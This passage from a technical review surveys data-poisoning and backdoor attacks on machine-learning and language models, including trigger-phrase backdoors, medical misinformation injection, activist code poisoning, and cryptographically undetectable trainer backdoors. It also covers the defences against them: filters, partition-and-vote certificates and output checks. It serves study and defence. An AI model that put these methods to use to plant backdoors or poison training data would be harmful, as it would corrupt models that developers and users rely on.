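Manual review also becomes less practical if the number of poisoned items stays constant as the dataset grows. With 22 times as many items, the reviewer in the earlier filter example would have to look through almost 1,000 clean items for every poisoned one, instead of 44. Automatic deletion avoids this problem, because a developer who deletes every flagged document loses 1% of the clean data in both cases, which is usually acceptable.

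Filters that look for statistical patterns also have more difficulty detecting a fixed number of poisons as the dataset grows. In the analysis behind spectral signatures, a group of poisons adds variance roughly in proportion to its share of the data. If the dataset grows 22-fold and the number of poisons stays the same, the added variance falls to about 1/22 of its earlier size and is harder to distinguish from the natural variation in the text.

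### Limits of the experiment

The 250 documents would probably be easy to filter. Souly and colleagues put them straight into the training data, so the experiment didn't test whether they would pass a quality check. The documents contain long runs of random tokens, which have very high perplexity, so a filter that scores documents by perplexity should flag most of them. An attacker who wanted to pass such a filter would need to choose a behaviour that a model can learn from readable text.

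Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple responses to a fixed phrase. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as making an AI agent take a harmful action only in certain situations, would need more poisoned examples. The rule also did not hold for the attack by Draganov and colleagues, whose success depended on the poison's share of the data instead of the number of examples. That poison survived 11 data-level defences, but audits of the trained model sometimes revealed it.

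It is also uncertain whether the result holds for larger models. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and leading companies train much larger ones, often on far more text per parameter. Doubling the usual amount of text made no clear difference for the two smaller models. This is some evidence that the result would hold, but it covers only a small part of the difference between the experiment and the models those companies train.

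A backdoor also has to survive the training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the success rate of the German backdoor to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This setup favoured the victim, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real victim might not know what that behaviour is. The earlier studies that Souly and colleagues cite reached different conclusions about how well backdoors survive. One found that gibberish backdoors persisted through later training while most backdoors for harmful requests did not, and another found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models.

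### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

An attacker can also do harm without a trigger, by adding false claims about a subject to the training data. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues simulated such an attack by adding AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where Oermann works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful answers.

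Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes a test in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 false articles, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The attack took little time to prepare, since the researchers had generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. The effect is much weaker than the near-total change of behaviour in a successful backdoor, but it reaches people who ask ordinary medical questions without a trigger. The test doesn't show whether the number of articles or their share of the data determined the harm.

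These poisons would be harder to filter than gibberish, because a false article can be as fluent as a true one. A reviewer needs medical knowledge to tell them apart. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, describes screening by experts as impractical and prohibitively expensive at this scale. An attacker can also hide the text from human readers. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on brain surgery without anaesthesia. An attacker could place it in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but a crawler might collect it.

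Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, probably because the benchmarks cover medicine broadly. A model can give worse advice about vaccines and still answer almost every test question as before. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) similarly found that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean versions on standard benchmarks.

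Oermann's team therefore checked the models' answers instead of the training data. Their program compares medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. That figure is a true positive rate, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the program would flag by mistake.

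### Filters on crowdsourced examples

A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for a developer to check every example with a resource-intensive method. Furukawa and Oprea tested four filters on a set of mathematics questions and answers containing 5,040 benign examples and 100 poisons. The poisons were readable, relevant to the subject and free of harmful content.

Three of the filters were anomaly detectors, which learn what typical text looks like and flag whatever differs from it most. The researchers ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses and on both together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples. The fourth filter was a language model that checked whether each example was relevant, responsive and safe, and whether it respected privacy and other safeguards.

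They scored the filters by F1, which combines precision, $P$, with the true positive rate, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that catches no poisons. It is low if either $P$ or $R$ is low. In this dataset, a filter that flagged every example would catch all the poisons, but its precision would be only 1.9% and its F1 about 0.04. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02.

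| Filter | Best F1 | Text it checked |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD (anomaly detector) | 0.378 | Responses |
| DATE (anomaly detector) | 0.038 | Instructions |
| Language model as judge | 0.024 | Both |
| SIK (anomaly detector) | 0.020 | Responses |

Only CVDD did clearly better than these trivial strategies. Its precision was 36.9% and its true positive rate 38.8%, meaning it caught about 38 poisons and wrongly flagged about 65 clean examples. It found no poisons when it checked only the instructions, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which part to check. Five of the ten combinations of filter and text caught nothing.

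Furukawa and Oprea made the test easier for the detectors by setting the cutoff at 2%, the true share of poison, which a real developer wouldn't know. The poisons were also fairly common. With the same error rates on 100 poisons among 100,000 clean examples, CVDD's F1 would fall to about 0.05.

The language model judge probably did poorly because it assessed each example separately, and each poison was a reasonable example by the judge's standards. Poisons of this kind may be suspicious only as a group, for instance if one contributor's examples share an unusual pattern. A developer with records of who submitted each example could check for such patterns.

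### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group of activists began openly trying to poison language models. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes their project, Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned data. One member of the group told The Register, a technology news site, that its members work for major US AI companies. The group says on the project's website that it wants to damage machine intelligence, which it considers a threat to the human species.

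The poisons consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Because Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, the 250-document result is a poor guide to how much poison it needs. Clean text doesn't counteract a secret trigger, because the trigger doesn't appear in it, but the web contains a great deal of working code that contradicts the faulty examples. The project would probably have to poison a substantial share of a model's training code, as the indiscriminate attacks on images did with training images.

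The project's openness also helps companies because anyone can collect samples, as with Nightshade. A company could train a detector on them or block the addresses that serve them. Companies can also run code to test whether it works, which they can't do with an essay, although testing large amounts of unfamiliar code would be slow and miss some errors.

Within about a week of the launch, Landymore wrote that it was not yet clear how many site owners would take part or whether companies could easily filter out the data. Counting the participating websites would show how much poison was available, but not how much of it reached a model.

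AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that other groups spreading false claims online once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can repeat a false claim from a page the search engine has just retrieved, so the error is not evidence that anyone had poisoned the underlying model's training data. The article also describes a Reddit community about data poisoning that had gained 46,000 followers since January.

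## Training that limits damage without finding the poison

The filters in the earlier cases all rely on some difference between poisoned and clean data, as does EPIC, which removes examples with isolated gradients. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) doesn't look for poisons. It divides the training data among many models, so that each example influences only one, and has the models vote on every prediction. If the winning prediction leads by enough votes, a small number of poisons can't change the result, however well the attacker has disguised them.

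### Partition and vote

1. The victim chooses a number of models, $k$, and a fixed rule that assigns each training example to one of $k$ partitions.
2. The victim trains one model on each partition.
3. For each new input, every model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The rule that assigns each example to a partition can use only that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of partitions, $k$, and take the remainder. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixel values add up to 391,207 always goes to partition 7, whatever else is in the dataset. If the rule instead assigned examples to partitions in turn, one poison inserted at the start would push every later example into a different partition and could affect all 50 models.

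Training must also always produce the same model from the same partition, so the victim sorts the examples in each partition and fixes the random numbers that training uses.

### The guarantee

Suppose 35 of 50 models classify a picture as a dog and 15 classify it as a cat. An inserted poison lands in only one partition, so it does not change the other 49 models. At worst, the remaining model switches its vote from "dog" to "cat", which narrows the gap by two. Nine poisons can reduce the gap from 20 votes to two, leaving "dog" ahead by 26 to 24. Ten can at most force a tie.

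In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the result can't change as long as the number of insertions and removals is at most

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The prediction's certificate is $r$, which in the example is 10 if "dog" wins ties and 9 if "cat" does.

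Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts a new version that may be assigned to another partition. A certificate of nine changes therefore covers nine inserted examples but only four altered ones.

The victim can calculate a certificate from suspect data, because the argument also works in reverse. If models trained on that data vote 35 to 15, and it contains at most nine inserted poisons, then clean data would have produced the same answer. This holds even if the attacker knows the data, the assignment rule and the training procedure. Several poisons in one partition can still change only one vote.

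A certified prediction can still be wrong. Certificates also cover backdoors only in part, because the vote offers no protection against a trigger that would fool models trained on clean data. Unlike the 2017 certificates for filtered data, DPA's certificates apply to individual predictions and don't assume that training and test data are alike.

### Certified results and their cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The table's last column shows the largest number of insertions or removals at which Levine and Feizi could still certify half of the test images.

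| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
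| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With $k$ models, a certificate can't exceed $k/2$, so large certificates require many models. But adding models leaves each with less data, so they make more mistakes and the vote splits. For handwritten digits, 20 images per model are enough for a useful vote. For CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 leaves each with only 200 images, and the number of changes tolerated falls from nine to five.

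The defense greatly reduces ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the networks in the earlier experiments reached about 95% on clean data. Levine and Feizi used an older type of network, which probably explains part of the gap. Training all 50 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and training 1,000 took about five hours. Every prediction also requires running all the models.

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the images without labels, and use the labels in its own partition only for the final step. The victim assigns images to partitions by their position in a sorted list. Changing a label doesn't change that position, so it affects one partition instead of possibly two. With 1,000 models, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, or 0.8% of the data, with 89% ordinary accuracy.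 It gives no guarantee against clean-label poisons, because attackers create those by changing the images.

### Why a small share is still too much

Suppose a victim wants to tolerate inserted poisons equal to a share $p$ of $N$ training examples. Since the certificate is at most $k/2$, the victim needs at least $2pN$ models, which limits the average number of examples per model:

$$k \ge 2pN \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{N}{k} \le \frac{1}{2p}$$

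| Share of poison to tolerate | Most examples each model can have, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 |

Collecting more data doesn't raise the share of poisoned data a victim can tolerate, because the size of the dataset cancels out. These limits are also optimistic, because they assume that all the models agree. The median certificate of nine changes is too small to cover even the backdoor that needed only 20 well-chosen CIFAR-10 images, or 0.04% of the data. Those poisons replaced existing images, so they count as up to 40 changes.

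Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on a larger dataset of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs at reduced resolution. A single model classified 52.5% of test images correctly. Voting among three models lowered this to 35.9%, and voting among 16 to 18.3%. Even with 16 models, DPA can't certify a prediction against more than eight changes to the training data, or about 0.0006% of it.

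Computation was less of a problem than accuracy. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller partitions, which cut the total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9 with 16 models. Classifying the 50,000 test images took about six to eight times as long as with one model, depending on how many images they processed at once.

The same arithmetic applies to the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. A developer would need at least 500 models to certify a prediction against 250 insertions. If the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in that experiment were split among 500 models, each would get 520 million. At the same ratio of text to parameters, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the smallest model in the experiment had 600 million.

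A larger dataset can help against a fixed number of poisoned examples, because it can be split into more partitions of the same size. But developers usually collect more text to train larger models, which need larger partitions.

Even a better defence than voting might not escape this limit. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to predict an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisons among $N$ examples. For instance, if a task needs 1,000 examples, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate about 50 poisons. The intuition is that with more poisons than that, a random sample of 1,000 examples would probably include at least one.

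Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one in which each class has a bell-shaped distribution. If it holds generally, voting is close to the best possible defence, apart from a constant factor, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from fewer examples. The researchers doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on traffic signs, without losing accuracy, by changing only how they randomly varied the training images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes a separate improvement by letting the models' training sets overlap in a controlled way.

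### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended certificates to language models and tightened existing certificates against label changes, but each result applies only to a restricted kind of attack or model.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, used voting to protect a language model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote select a different valid tool call. That is more than the 50 to 90 poisons that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the task was different.

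The certificate is close to the maximum of 250 because almost all the copies agreed, but their vote chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote. Running the copies one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds, though a developer with enough processors could run them at the same time.

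Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between preventing any change in an answer and preventing a change to a particular harmful answer. Suppose 100 models cast 60 votes for A, 35 for B and 5 for a harmful answer, C. Thirteen poisons could be enough to make B win, but an attacker would need at least 29 to put C ahead of both A and B. With 28, C would have only 33 votes, and either A or B would have at least 34 of the remaining 67.

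Longer texts are harder to protect because changing one word affects the words after it. With 20 models trained on examples of preferred responses, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that one poison would not change about the first six tokens, on average. Against nine poisons, the average was half a token or less.

Voting certificates assume that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote seven to three between two classes, with ties going to the current winner. The usual certificate covers two changed labels. If each of the seven models needs at least 40 changed labels before it switches, an attacker needs at least 120 to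 switch three of them, and the certificate rises to 119.

On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 changed labels with only ten models, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. Levine and Feizi reached 392 with a different type of model. A single model trained on all the data still had some certified predictions at 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the dataset, while a vote of 1,000 models can't certify more than 500. In several comparisons, one model had better certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same type, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether partitioning always helps. Their exact calculations apply to infinitely wide neural networks, which real ones only approximate, and to attackers who change nothing but labels.

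Another method calculates limits on how far poisons could move a model's parameters during training, without using voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies this to a medical image classifier that a victim fine-tunes on scans showing drusen, which are deposits in the eye. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 images in each batch of 6,000 had wrong labels. When the attacker could slightly alter the images instead of the labels, about 500 per batch were enough to remove that advantage. These shares are much larger than in the voting results, but the victim starts from a trained model and distinguishes only two classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that limits of this kind quickly become too loose to be useful, especially with more classes.

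In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (November 2026), Gosch, Chen and colleagues still described partitioning and voting as the state of the art for images, but showed that it fails on networks of connected records, where few records have labels. On one such dataset with seven classes, 281 partitions left an average of four labelled records in each. Even with 80 partitions, accuracy was only about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model. Their remedy is to let each model label more records for itself, using only the labels in its own partition, so that one poisoned label still affects only one vote.

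### Protection beyond the certificate

A vote often withstands more poisons than its certificate covers, because a real attack usually needs several poisons to change one model. Wang and Feizi tested this on ImageNet with a simple dirty-label backdoor. With 32 poisons, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single model and 23% against a vote of 16 models, each trained on only about two of the poisons. The certificates covered at most eight changes. With 384 poisons, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against both.

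An attack with a much smaller trigger needed more poisons. With 1,281 poisons, it succeeded 67% of the time against one model and 0.4% of the time against a vote among 16. The vote is a poor choice on ImageNet because its ordinary accuracy is only 18.3%, but the loss of accuracy can be smaller on other tasks. In one of Ghitu and Wicker's tests, an attacker poisoned 10% of the examples of preferred responses, and a vote among 20 language models reduced the attack success rate from 49% to 6%.

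Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data might offer some practical protection against backdoors that need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. If it took about 250 poisoned documents to backdoor each of 16 language models, an attacker would need more than 2,000 to control a majority. Nobody appears to have tested this in pretraining, and each model would have only a sixteenth of the text to learn from.

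### An ensemble used as a filter

A group of models can also filter the training data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tested such a filter for a malware detector that regularly retrains on new files. Three models examined different features of each file, and the filter admitted a file only if all three agreed. It removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered poisons but also discarded 15.5% of the clean data. At those rates, a batch with 10,000 clean files and 100 such poisons would lose about 1,550 clean files, and about four poisons would remain.

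Unlike DPA, this filter gives no guarantee. One of the three models caught 94.2% of the poisons by itself, while the others caught 25.0% and 18.4%, so the result depends almost entirely on one model. If an attacker evaded that model, the other two might catch few of the poisons.

The heavily altered poisons also did less harm than the most lightly altered ones. When they entered the training data with the wrong label, the share of malware that the detector caught fell only from 94.7% to 93.1%. The most lightly altered poisons reduced it to 86.0%, although they made up a smaller share of the data. In that case the detector also wrongly flagged fewer harmless files, 0.9% instead of 3.2%, which shows that part of the drop came from a stricter threshold. Its ability to rank malware above harmless files was almost unchanged, so resetting the threshold might undo much of the damage. Dolejš and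 colleagues describe their evaluation, which used a reduced set of 12,500 files, as preliminary.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

Partitioning protects a victim who trains the models or can trust whoever does. If a company pays someone else to train its model, the trainer could plant a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

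They proved that such a backdoor can be undetectable. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ the backdoored one. For every efficient test $D$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big| \approx 0$$

The test therefore flags both models about equally often. The result has two versions, which differ in what the test can access.

The first version works for any model but covers only tests that submit inputs and observe the answers. The supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Finding an input on which the original and altered models differ would be as hard as forging a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

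The second version holds even if the buyer can inspect the model's parameters and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple types of network. One of them computes random features of the input,

$$\varphi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

and classifies $x$ by the sign of a weighted sum of these features. An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random. The dishonest one picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every feature and therefore the decision.

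To detect this, the buyer would have to distinguish the skewed vectors from truly random ones, which is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The proof that this is hard assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

This theorem doesn't apply to an outsider who can only supply data, such as images or web pages, because they can't choose the random numbers or add a signature check to the model. In the second version, the dishonest trainer uses the buyer's data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the data would reveal nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, given the success of spectral signatures.

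"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" discusses ways for a buyer to limit the damage without finding the backdoor. The buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The buyer could also add random noise to each input before classifying it, which can disrupt small, carefully chosen changes. But the buyer has to know roughly how large those changes are, and a trainer who expects the noise can prepare larger ones. Further training doesn't reliably help, because the backdoor built with digital signatures can survive it.

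In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (October 2026) proved that a data supplier can't plant a backdoor whose trigger is too hard for any efficient defender to learn to recognise. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor using 250 examples, each with a label that depends on whether the input contains the trigger. The victim's training procedure learned to recognise the trigger from those examples, so a defender with 250 similar examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises it too.

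Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger and assumes that the defender has collected enough labelled examples of inputs with and without it. A defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have them. The theorem also requires the poisoned inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later works. That appears to exclude the attacks by Qi and colleagues, who used weaker triggers in training than afterwards. Kaneko also explicitly excludes poisons whose inputs the attacker has optimised against a secret key.
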